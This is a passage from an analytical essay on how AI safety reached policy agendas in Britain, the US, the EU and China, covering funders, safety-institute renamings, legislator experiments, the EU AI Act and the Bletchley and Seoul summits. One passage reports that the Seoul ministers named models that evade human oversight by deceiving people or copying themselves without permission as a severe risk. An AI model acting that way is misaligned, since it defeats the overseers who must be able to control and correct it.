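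Former staff partly blame the organisation, which hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong jobs. They also blame funders for preferring research to advocacy, and estimate that less than 3% of the money for AI safety goes to advocacy. Funders had reasons for caution, since a clumsy campaign could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. Tax rules also discourage them. Americans can't deduct gifts to organisations that mainly lobby, and many foundations avoid such groups.

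The closure fits a narrower version of the third explanation, in which the largest donors chose how officials would hear about extreme risks and favored experts and fellows over open lobbying. It counts against the idea that donors flooded Congress with demands for action on those risks.

### Access, staff, text and outcomes

Money clearly bought access and staff. The Horizon placements are documented, and so are the grants to the think tanks whose experts testified. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. But the federal documents that Schiff studied, which run to 2020, barely mention loss of control. Although the money had put specialists in Washington by then, officials were still mostly interested in other things.

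Influence on the text of legislation is harder to trace. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND, a large research institute, $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI. That month Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people outside RAND and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Politico obtained the email, and RAND said that the proposal was unfinished and that donors had no influence on its recommendations. By the autumn Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had a licensing plan. The timing suggests a link, but Altman had also been recommending licences, and nobody has shown that the senators used Alstott's text. The Center for AI Policy, which had far less money, said that congressional offices had accepted its edits to three draft bills.

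The best evidence that donors' money affected an outcome comes from RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. He had founded the Georgetown centre and worked in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he joined a trust that helps to oversee Anthropic. The Washington Examiner reports that in October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week. Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October. Matheny was speaking to his own staff and may have overstated their influence, but he was in a position to know. Licensing, which he and Alstott also recommended, did not become law.

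As for industry, Tanglis and O'Grady claim that the surge of lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. They show that lobbying grew and that Congress passed no major AI law, but not that the first caused the second, and Congress fails to pass most bills anyway. Still, as NDTV Profit points out, blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, because a bill has to get through the House, the Senate and the president, and opponents need to stop it only once. It is also hard to tell when lobbyists have succeeded, because a bill that never reaches a vote leaves little evidence of who stopped it.

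The industry's allies did badly when they needed Congress to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, the kind of preemption that Leading the Future was set up to win. Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order in December. Backing a winning candidate didn't guarantee support either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, a Florida Republican who was elected governor and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

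## The case that governments acted for their own purposes

Donors and companies could pay for advisers and campaigns, but politicians made the decisions about AI safety. The fourth explanation is that leaders took up the subject when it served other aims, such as international standing, security or investment, and dropped or renamed it when it no longer did. If so, advocates, scientists and donors mattered mainly because they provided what governments already wanted.

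Motives are hard to observe because leaders announce the respectable ones, and claims about the others come from critics. The best evidence is a record of the motive from before the decision, or a decision that makes little sense without that motive.

### Britain after leaving the European Union

The AI Now Institute describes a British government that was both boastful and anxious about AI. Its strategies called Britain a "global superpower" in AI, and ministers liked to rank it third, behind the United States and China. But much of that claim depended on Google's DeepMind. Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers was 7.2% with DeepMind and 1.9% without it. Britain also ranked tenth in computing capacity, with only 1.4% of the world's total, and its market was probably too small to lead other countries to adopt its rules, as the European Union's can.

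AI safety suited a country in this position. Testing other people's models requires skilled staff and the companies' permission, but it costs far less than building competing ones. Sunak was open about the motive, saying in a June 2023 speech that he wanted Britain to be the home of global AI safety regulation.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the Bletchley summit and defended it in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He thought it self-evident that leading on AI safety was in Britain's interest. He also called the summit something of a coup, since few people at the height of the Brexit crisis would have expected other countries to let Britain take the lead. AI Now did not share his admiration for the policy but described much the same ambition.

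This explains why Sunak wanted to lead on something, but not why he chose extreme risks. He could have held a summit on AI in medicine, where the National Health Service's data gave Britain an advantage. Something else, perhaps Hogarth's essay or the scientists' warnings, had made safety look like the right subject by the spring of 2023.

### The United States and its rivalry with China

In Kingdon's theory, a condition can become a problem when a country falls behind a competitor, and American officials have long seen AI in those terms. The Biden administration was also interested in safety. Biden's executive order on AI came out two days before the Bletchley summit, and some journalists wrote that the United States had upstaged Britain, the host. Martin preferred the explanation that the summit had given the Americans a deadline. On either account, they seem to have wanted something to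 present at the summit.

Under Trump the rivalry is explicit. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new centre would assess adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and track international competition. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and ensure American "dominance" of international standards. A March 2026 briefing by NIST (2026) listed the centre's five areas of focus. Two were about increasing the use of American AI, at home and abroad, and a third was tracking competition with China.

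The rivalry with China also gave the administration a reason to keep the centre. The administration was worried about Chinese models and needed people who could test them, and the centre already had some who were hired under Biden.

### France and India

The evidence on France and India is more circumstantial. Both governments left the word "safety" out of their summits' names. On the eve of the Paris meeting, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France, so the summit was also a chance to advertise the country to investors. In 2023 Martin described India as "acutely conscious of its market power". He doubted that the governments of most of the world's population would go along with what looked like an Anglo-American discussion.

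Yet Rachovitsa lists both countries among those that have set up AI safety institutes. If their leaders cared only about investment and standing, they must have thought an institute would help with one or the other. It may have, since an institute is a fairly cheap way to join the international discussion.

### China, where leaders face no contested election

Kingdon's politics stream assumes elections and a free press, so the framework has to be adapted for China. Herweg and colleagues replace the danger of losing an election with dangers to the regime's stability or to the leader's own position. People who want the government to notice a problem can't rely on journalists, so they appeal to the leader, and those who succeed usually work near him or in the bureaucracy. A proposal he is unlikely to approve has very little chance, but one he cares about can go ahead even if it is expensive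 or technically doubtful.

Other interests still have some influence. Herweg and colleagues cite research on urban housing demolition in China, where property companies and local governments twice blocked a reform. Personnel changes below the top leadership also matter, because a new minister or senior official may listen to people whom the last one ignored.

China's AI policy fits this account reasonably well. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a series of rules for particular technologies, influenced by national security and economic development. The 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". That provision makes sense if the problem is a chatbot criticizing the Communist Party to millions of users, though an American regulator would have no use for it.

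Herweg and colleagues expect bureaucrats to report a problem more readily when their own government's policies did not cause it. In 2023, American companies were building most of the models that alarmed people, so a Chinese official could raise extreme risks without criticising anyone at home. The theory predicts that Chinese officials will become more careful about what they say as Chinese companies catch up, but the opposite could happen if the leadership came to see loss of control of AI as a threat to its own power.

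China is a poor place to test the fourth explanation against the first, because its leader dominates politics so much that his purposes will explain most outcomes. Herweg and colleagues also think autocracies are likely to see "commissioning", in which a leader picks a solution and its supporter then campaigns for it. An instruction from above then looks like successful advocacy.

### From safety to security

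The renaming of the British and American institutes is a better test. If leaders had supported AI safety only while it was useful to them, the institutes' work should have changed or declined when their names changed.

Peter Kyle, Britain's Technology Secretary, announced the AI Security Institute in Munich on 14 February 2025, three days after Britain had declined to sign the Paris declaration. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government's press release, gave both security and growth as motives in its title. The institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This work would raise public confidence in AI, which would encourage people to use it and help the economy. The press release also announced an agreement with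 Anthropic on using AI in public services, negotiated by a new Sovereign AI unit.

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth, still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start. This slightly oversimplifies the institute's history, because its stated goal at its launch in 2023, according to eWeek, was to "explore all the risks", including social harms.

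Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave further reasons in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. He said that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, that other government programmes were dealing with bias, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly been rising for 18 months. The last reason is an indicator in Kingdon's sense, and would support the second explanation if Kyle was sincere. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

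Rachovitsa defines security as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious people, and safety as covering the full range of intended and unintended risks. She concludes that both institutes now work only on security. Kyle's letter suggests otherwise for Britain. In July 2025 the British institute also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control, which is closer to safety than to security as she defines them.

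The American change was sharper in tone. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and limited the centre's tests to "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the centre's main role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie, writing for an American advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of its core mission. Carvao (2025) thought the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

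| | Before renaming | After renaming |
|---|---|---|
| British mandate | All risks, including social harms | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and some work on loss of control; bias dropped |
| British budget | About $65 million a year | About $60–80 million a year |
| American mandate | Safety tests and guidelines | Voluntary standards, "demonstrable risks", foreign AI and competition |
| American budget | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |

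The budgets are the strongest evidence of continuity. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the American body received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, the first of which was under Biden. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts this at about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, or a little under $60 million. Britain originally committed £100 million over two years, about $65 million a year, so it has probably not cut the institute's budget by much, if at all.

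Both institutes kept their specialists when they were renamed. The British institute added a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and, according to Transformer, now has more than three times as many staff as its American counterpart, CAISI. CAISI kept Paul Christiano, who had advised Hogarth's taskforce in 2023, as its head of AI safety. Its departures and rapid succession of directors came in 2026, long after the renaming.

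The American institute's published work changed more. In late 2024 it published tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models that it had run jointly with Britain. In September 2025 the renamed centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found inferior to American ones in performance and security. DeepSeek had become famous that January, so any testing body might have examined it, but the choice suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI. The United States also stayed out of two joint testing exercises by the international network of institutes, which Britain helped to lead.

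CAISI continued to test American models. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on pre-release testing. But in June 2026, a year after the renaming, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. It could still issue general advice, and NIST lists guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Transformer notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic documented new models that year, they listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

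The American centre got its third name in September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order defines the new term as whatever the law already calls AI, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the 2025 mandate, with "SI" in place of "AI", so only the label changed this time. The change was probably meant to improve AI's image, since Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) cites a poll in which 79% of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models.

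Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes. Britain also made small cuts to its institute's work, and the United States then gradually changed what the public could see. Both governments kept testing AI models, which supports a milder version of the fourth explanation, in which leaders keep the parts of AI safety they can use and find a new reason for them. The critics are right that some work was lost, but it was mostly work on bias and fairness, and Britain added work on fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms.

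### Whose purposes?

Supporters of the first explanation can accept nearly all of this. Leaders' aims belong to the politics stream, and Herweg and colleagues assume that policy-makers know they want to stay in power but often don't know which policies they want. A policy entrepreneur can therefore offer a policy to a prime minister who is looking for a way to raise his country's standing.

The two explanations differ over how much the leader had decided before the entrepreneur arrived. If Sunak wanted Britain to lead on something and Hogarth or others persuaded him to choose extreme risks, then advocates affected the agenda. If he had already chosen safety and recruited Hogarth to carry it out, he was commissioning work that another investor could have done. Dated correspondence from the spring of 2023 could settle this.

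The accounts also differ on timing. In the policy-window account, a new government is an obvious opportunity for change, but Labour kept the institute's name for its first seven months in office and changed it less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration. That timing fits Rachovitsa's view that Britain was following American priorities, although Britain can't have copied the American renaming, which came nearly four months after its own.

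The fourth explanation has its own weaknesses. A sufficiently inventive analyst can find a selfish purpose behind any decision, and the explanation tends to treat a government as a single actor. In 2026, while the White House was sidelining CAISI, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to make CAISI permanent and double its budget to $20 million. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, thought CAISI would eventually need about $100 million.

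A fairer test would be whether a government adopts safety measures that damage its own purposes. Leaders acting only for those purposes should avoid such measures, and Labour's failure to introduce the binding rules it had promised fits this well. If Britain did pass binding rules, against the wishes of companies whose investment it was seeking and with no foreign government or alarmed public demanding them, the fourth explanation would not easily account for it, and advocates would have a good claim to the credit.

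## Whether advocates caused the rise or followed it

All four explanations allow that advocates were active, but they differ on what would have happened without that activity. Advocates were decisive if, without them, extreme risks would have stayed off the agenda or government measures would have been absent or much weaker. Nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without the Future of Life Institute, so the evidence is indirect and consists of the order of events, the differences between countries and the wording of official texts.

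| If the rise came mainly from | Timing | Countries | Official texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates using a policy window | Officials change their plans soon after contact with advocates | Extreme risks rise furthest where advocates have access | Unusual details match what advocates had already proposed |
| AI progress and expert warnings | Attention follows new models and warnings | Attention rises about equally wherever officials see the same models | Officials write the measures with scientific advisers |
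| Funders and companies | Grants and placed fellows come before the attention | Attention is highest where donors spend most | Measures match funded groups' proposals and spare companies' current products |
| Governments' own purposes | Attention follows elections, rivalries and diplomatic openings | Each country picks the risks that suit its aims | Officials reuse their own earlier plans |

Timing is the least useful evidence for telling the explanations apart. Bill Joy wanted to halt research as early as 2000, and for almost any government measure, some advocate had already asked for something similar. Britain's sequence of essay, taskforce and summit in 2023 could fit every explanation in the table.

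Comparing countries helps a little more, because every government could see AI progress, so it can't explain why they chose different measures. But advocates were working in London, Brussels and Washington, so comparing those capitals can't isolate their effect. They presumably had much less access in Beijing, but so much else differs there that the comparison proves little.

### Emails to 7,300 legislators

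One part of the advocates' story is easy to test, namely that an unsolicited message from a policy group can get a legislator interested in AI. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment on this from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Daniel Schiff, who had also studied the federal documents, and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States.

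Each office received one of six emails at random, so about 1,200 offices got each one if the researchers divided them evenly. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only introduced the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind came in two frames, one about economic and geopolitical competition and the other about social and ethical effects. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar that December.

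Expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% over the control group and stories raised it by 34%, which the study treats as equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 5% of the control group had responded, 6.7% of those sent stories would have. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this held for both parties. Legislators responded more in states that had not yet legislated on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and resources.

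The email each recipient got was chosen at random, so the content of the emails must have caused the difference, apart from random error. This is the strongest evidence of cause in this dispute. The result for states without AI laws also fits the policy-window account, in which officials new to a subject are the easiest to reach.

But the experiment measured clicks, not whether anyone changed their mind or sponsored a bill. Every group received an email, so it measures the effect of adding a story to a bare introduction, but not the effect of being contacted at all.

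Neither frame in the experiment concerned extreme risks. A story about Robert Williams has a real victim and a mistake that anyone can understand, while a warning about loss of control has to tell a story about the future. Legislators may find that more gripping or may find it silly, and the experiment gives no reason to expect one reaction over the other.

A better test would follow legislators' positions on actual bills. The political scientist Adam Zelizer describes one in *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, a Niskanen Center interview about his work in a Southern state legislature. He met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills, chosen at random from 16, to see whether the information changed their positions. Nobody seems to have tried this with a frontier AI bill.

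### Who moved first on Twitter

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether the public leads politicians on AI or follows them. He collected 4.9 million #AI tweets from 2017 to 2019, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He sorted them by keyword into three frames, which could overlap: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries.

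His main model compares the two groups week by week:

Congress's tweets in week *t* = *a* + *b* × (the public's tweets in week *t*) + error in week *t*

The error term allows for patterns carried over from earlier weeks. In most versions, Schiff used week-to-week changes so that a shared upward trend would not look like influence. The number of interest is *b*. The table gives the results as percentages of normal activity for a one-standard-deviation rise in the other side's tweets. The *p*-value is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none.

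| Subject | Change in Congress's tweets when the public tweets more | *p* | Change in the public's tweets when Congress tweets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | +22.4% | 0.003 | +2.4% |
| Innovation | +20.2% | 0.015 | +1.7% |
| Ethics | +13.1% | 0.149 | +2.8% |
| Competition | +3.7% | 0.733 | +1.4% |

The public therefore seems to influence Congress much more than Congress influences the public, though only on AI in general and on innovation. The effect amounts to only about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress.

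Whether the public moved first is less certain. The model compares tweets within the same week, so it can't distinguish a senator who tweeted on Thursday in response to the public from one who tweeted on Monday before it. When Schiff used only the public's tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects shrank and were no longer significant. A second model, which included all three groups and their past behaviour, showed a lead. Earlier tweets by the public accounted for 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention, and the newspaper for 4–5%. Most of the rest reflected Congress's own earlier tweeting. Schiff warns that none of this is firm proof of cause, since an outside event could have moved everyone at once.

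Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that concerned ethics rose from almost zero to about half, while among the public it rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Somebody other than the people tweeting about AI probably brought the subject to Congress. It could have been journalists, academics, congressional staff or campaign groups, but the study has no separate data on the last three. In his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) concluded that the American AI agenda "remains primarily expert-driven". This conclusion is consistent with a large role for policy entrepreneurs, but it doesn't identify any.

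A small, organised public may matter more than a large one. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a New York University research centre, reports that state legislators respond to constituents and national politicians, but more strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states. The research covered many subjects besides AI.

Schiff's data provide almost no evidence about extreme risks. His list of ethics keywords includes "human control" and words beginning with "safe" or "threat", along with "bias" and "privacy", so a tweet about machines escaping control would count the same as one about safe self-driving cars. He notes that a separate "AI safety" frame became prominent only in the 2020s, after his data end. A useful follow-up study would count extreme risks separately, treat advocacy groups as a fourth set of accounts, and extend to at least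 the end of 2023.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is a better case for studying who wrote what, because the negotiations began before ChatGPT and ended after it. The EU had been developing an AI policy since 2017, partly to protect consumers, according to Justo-Hanani's *The politics of Artificial Intelligence regulation and governance in the European Union*. Advocates for AI safety can therefore claim credit at most for the Act's provisions on general-purpose models.

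The European Commission's April 2021 proposal would have regulated AI by its use. A program that screened job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. This left a gap in the rules for models that could do both jobs and thousands of others.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, says that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Three months later Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France took over the chair and proposed handling such models separately. By late 2022 the member states had agreed that the models' providers should have some obligations. It seems very unlikely that 27 governments settled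 on that position because of ChatGPT, which was then only weeks old.

The European Parliament went further after ChatGPT's release. In April 2023 the twelve legislators who had been made to "pause and reflect" asked for extra rules, and in June the Parliament adopted a position that included special rules for foundation models. Under the final deal, reached in December 2023, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy, and most must also supply technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks.

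Risto Uuk applied Kingdon's framework to AI risk in 2019 and now heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute. His biography credits him with helping to shape these provisions. He therefore has a reason to credit advocates, so it is telling that he attributes much of the urgency to ChatGPT, writing that it made the gap "politically impossible to ignore".

Others give ChatGPT a larger role. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, writes that lawmakers added a parallel regime for general-purpose models because models such as ChatGPT arrived during the negotiations. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in a guide to the Act for American lawyers, likewise describe the general-purpose provisions as later additions that depart from the Act's basis in product safety. This supports the view that the provisions were not part of the Commission's original plan, but it doesn't show who supplied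 them.

The dates suggest that each reading is partly right. Covering general-purpose models was under discussion well before ChatGPT's release, and the stricter rules came after it. The early discussion is evidence against ChatGPT being the only cause, but it doesn't prove that advocates were responsible. Slovenian officials could have noticed the gap by reading the draft themselves, and OpenAI had offered developers access to GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, since 2020.

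Researchers known mostly for their work on present harms also demanded that the EU AI Act cover general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* presents a brief by Timnit Gebru and others making this demand, with more than 50 other signatories. The Act's coverage of general-purpose AI is therefore at best evidence that advocacy in general had an influence. The duties on systemic risk would be a better place to look for the influence of advocates concerned with extreme risks.

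National governments and companies then weakened the text. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, asks why the EU retreated between June and December 2023 after resisting the large American companies for months. Wang attributes the retreat to European start-ups, especially France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which had better access to their own governments than the American companies did and made technical claims that officials found more credible. France, Germany and Italy changed position, and the final deal applied the strictest duties to only a few models. Wang says the rest faced little more than encouragement to regulate themselves, but this understates the duties that Uuk lists for all providers. Still, the people who put general-purpose AI into the Act do not seem to have controlled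 how strict the rules became.

### Testing a causal story by its traces

Wang uses process tracing, in which a researcher takes one case, sets out the chain of events that each rival explanation requires, and looks for the evidence that each event should have left. Wang divides the negotiations into three stages between June 2022 and December 2023 and compares successive drafts with position papers and records of lobbying meetings. This approach suits the question of why the rules became weaker, but it can't settle where they came from, because the first stage begins ten months after the Future of Life Institute's submission.

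Some traces are much stronger evidence than others. Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for evidence that an explanation can't survive without. If advocates were the source of a rule, they must have proposed it before officials did. On Uuk's account, the Future of Life Institute passes this test for general-purpose AI, but so does everyone else who complained in August 2021. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be hard to explain in any other way, such as an email in which an official asks an advocate to draft a clause that later appears in the law. Failing to find such evidence proves much less than finding it, since most officials don't put such requests in writing.

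Distinctive wording is evidence of intermediate strength that advocates influenced a policy. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations of compute, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, and CFG, a European think tank, calls the Act's threshold the most ambitious to date. The two governments therefore probably didn't take their numbers from the same source. If a paper that advocates sent to negotiators had recommended exactly 10²⁵ before any official draft did, it would be valuable evidence of their influence.

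### A worked example

Bayes' rule can make this reasoning precise. Suppose a researcher starts out 40% confident that advocates were decisive for a particular rule (all numbers here are invented). She then searches the official text for an unusual phrase from the advocates' earlier proposal. If advocates were decisive, she thinks there is a 50% chance of finding it, because lawyers rewrite most of what they receive. If they were not, she puts the chance at 10%, because an official who had already decided to act might still borrow a convenient phrase.

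Now imagine 100 such rules. Advocates were decisive for 40 of them, and 20 of those contain the phrase. Of the other 60, 6 contain it. If she finds the phrase, her confidence should become

(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.20 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 77%.

If she doesn't find it, her confidence should fall to

(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.20 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 27%.

Finding a common phrase such as "risk assessment" would be weak evidence. If she had a 90% chance of finding it when advocates were decisive and a 70% chance when they weren't, finding it would raise her confidence that they were decisive only from 40% to 46%.

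The result depends heavily on how often officials borrow wording after making up their minds. If they did so 30% of the time instead of 10%, finding the unusual phrase would leave her only 53% confident. The rate may well be that high, because legislative staff are busy and a ready-made definition saves them work whether or not its author persuaded anybody. Someone who believes that ChatGPT made regulation inevitable can accept that advocates wrote a clause and still deny that they were decisive.

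Several traces together can be more convincing than one, but only if they are independent. An advocate's phrase in a legislator's amendment and the same phrase in the final law are nearly one piece of evidence, since the phrase may have reached the law through the amendment.

### Records that would settle it

For the AI Act, the most useful documents are the Future of Life Institute's submission of August 2021, the Slovenian and French drafts that followed, and the Parliament's drafts from early 2023, along with a record of who proposed each change. Emails and meeting notes would show whether negotiators had read the submission or discussed it with the institute. Researchers should be able to trace the source of the 10²⁵ threshold in the same way.

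In Britain, the equivalent records are messages between Downing Street, Hogarth and Clifford from spring 2023, especially the first to mention a summit. In the United States, researchers would need to compare dated drafts of Biden's order with the analyses that RAND's chief executive said had "informed" an executive action. Schiff and Schiff's experiment assigned emails at random, so researchers could also check whether the offices that received a story or expert information later sponsored more AI bills than the control group, though the effect of a single email would probably be too small to detect.

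Researchers also need to study proposals that failed. Advocates asked for a pause in 2023 and did not get one, and they must have made many smaller requests that officials ignored. A study of only the successful proposals will exaggerate advocates' influence, just as a list of only the disasters that led to laws exaggerates the influence of disasters.

The strongest evidence against the claim that advocates put general-purpose models on the AI Act's agenda would be an internal memo showing that officials in the Commission or the Slovenian government had identified the gap before August 2021. The claim would be strong if the files instead showed that officials defended the original design until the consultation responses arrived, then cited those responses when they changed it.

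## What summits do to the agenda

A summit is planned in advance, with a date, a host, a guest list and a text for governments to agree on, so it isn't a focusing event in Birkland's sense. It gives officials a deadline but, unlike an accident, doesn't show them that anything has gone wrong. Someone has to persuade them of that separately, and opponents have as long to prepare as advocates do.

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, in Britain, South Korea, France and India, and Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. The agenda has moved far from extreme risks over the series, though some of the work begun at the first two summits continues.

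### How advocates can use a summit

A summit acts as a deadline because officials and executives don't like to turn up with nothing to announce. Ciaran Martin, defending Bletchley for the Blavatnik School of Government, wrote that deadlines matter in bureaucracies, and that big technology companies are as bureaucratic as governments in this respect. The run-up to Bletchley supports him. Seven leading developers published their AI safety policies on 27 October 2023, five days before the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had encouraged them to do so beforehand. Without a summit, advocates asking for such policies would not normally have had a government asking as well.

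The host also chooses the summit's title and scope, and so decides which problem participants discuss. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, justified the focus on frontier AI by saying that global discussions had included no in-depth work solely on that subject. Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, a commentary for AlgorithmWatch, replied that well-funded organisations were already working on it, and that a government should counterbalance wealthy interests. He noted that technology companies had spent €113 million on lobbying the EU in 2022. By comparison, one of the main funds for European groups working on AI and rights spent about €2 million a year on advocacy.

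Even Martin, who approved of the summit, worried about this. He recalled that governments had prepared in good faith a decade or two earlier for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and had paid too little attention to the software flaws behind everyday data theft.

Expert papers can define the terms of a summit before the politicians arrive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Britain released a paper on the risks of frontier AI for Bletchley, and that an interim edition of the international scientific report was ready for Seoul. The commitments companies made at Seoul, six months after Bletchley, repeated most of the Bletchley declaration's definition of frontier AI almost word for word, so they don't cover older, simpler programs.

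Side events give people without an invitation a chance to speak. The consultation events before Bletchley reached a wider group than the roughly 150 people at the summit. France went further and let some outsiders sign the Paris statement. The copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists a European consumer organisation, the AI company Hugging Face and the Center for Democracy and Technology as signatories.

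Diplomats settle most of a summit text's wording in advance, so an advocate who arrives at the venue with an amendment is probably too late. All EU member states had voted to endorse the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). EU officials had a revised draft of the New Delhi text, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), eight days before that meeting.

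Organisers can also choose the next host early. The UK government (2023) confirmed the next two hosts, South Korea and France, on the first day of the Bletchley summit. This keeps a series going after its founder loses office, as Sunak did in 2024. It also gives the new host control over the subject, because the host picks the next summit's title.

### Bletchley and Seoul

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They called the issues of fairness, privacy and bias "critically important", but most of their specific plans concerned frontier AI. They named deliberate misuse and failures of control as its main dangers, with cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of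 the risks and to develop policies, which could differ between countries. The declaration sets no deadlines, though the governments intended to meet again in 2024.

The second day was for a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and the main AI companies, which did not include China. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outside experts tested models before and after release, and planned to share results where it was safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes this as a series with two tracks, a large one that includes China and a small one for American allies. The arrangement presumably made it easier for Sunak to get China to sign up to the principles, since American companies did not have to discuss testing with a Chinese minister present.

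The participants put off eight more ambitious subjects until later summits, according to the chair's summary. Some participants wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested treating a model as dangerous until someone proved it safe, letting governments test models during training, or requiring an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure.

South Korea held the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. On the first day, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and signed a statement of intent to build an international network of AI safety institutes. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

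The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific about extreme risks than anyone had been at Bletchley. They named two abilities that could make a model's risks severe: helping people outside governments obtain chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. China took part in the discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but did not sign.

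Sixteen companies also signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each promising to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The companies would choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

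### From safety to action to impact

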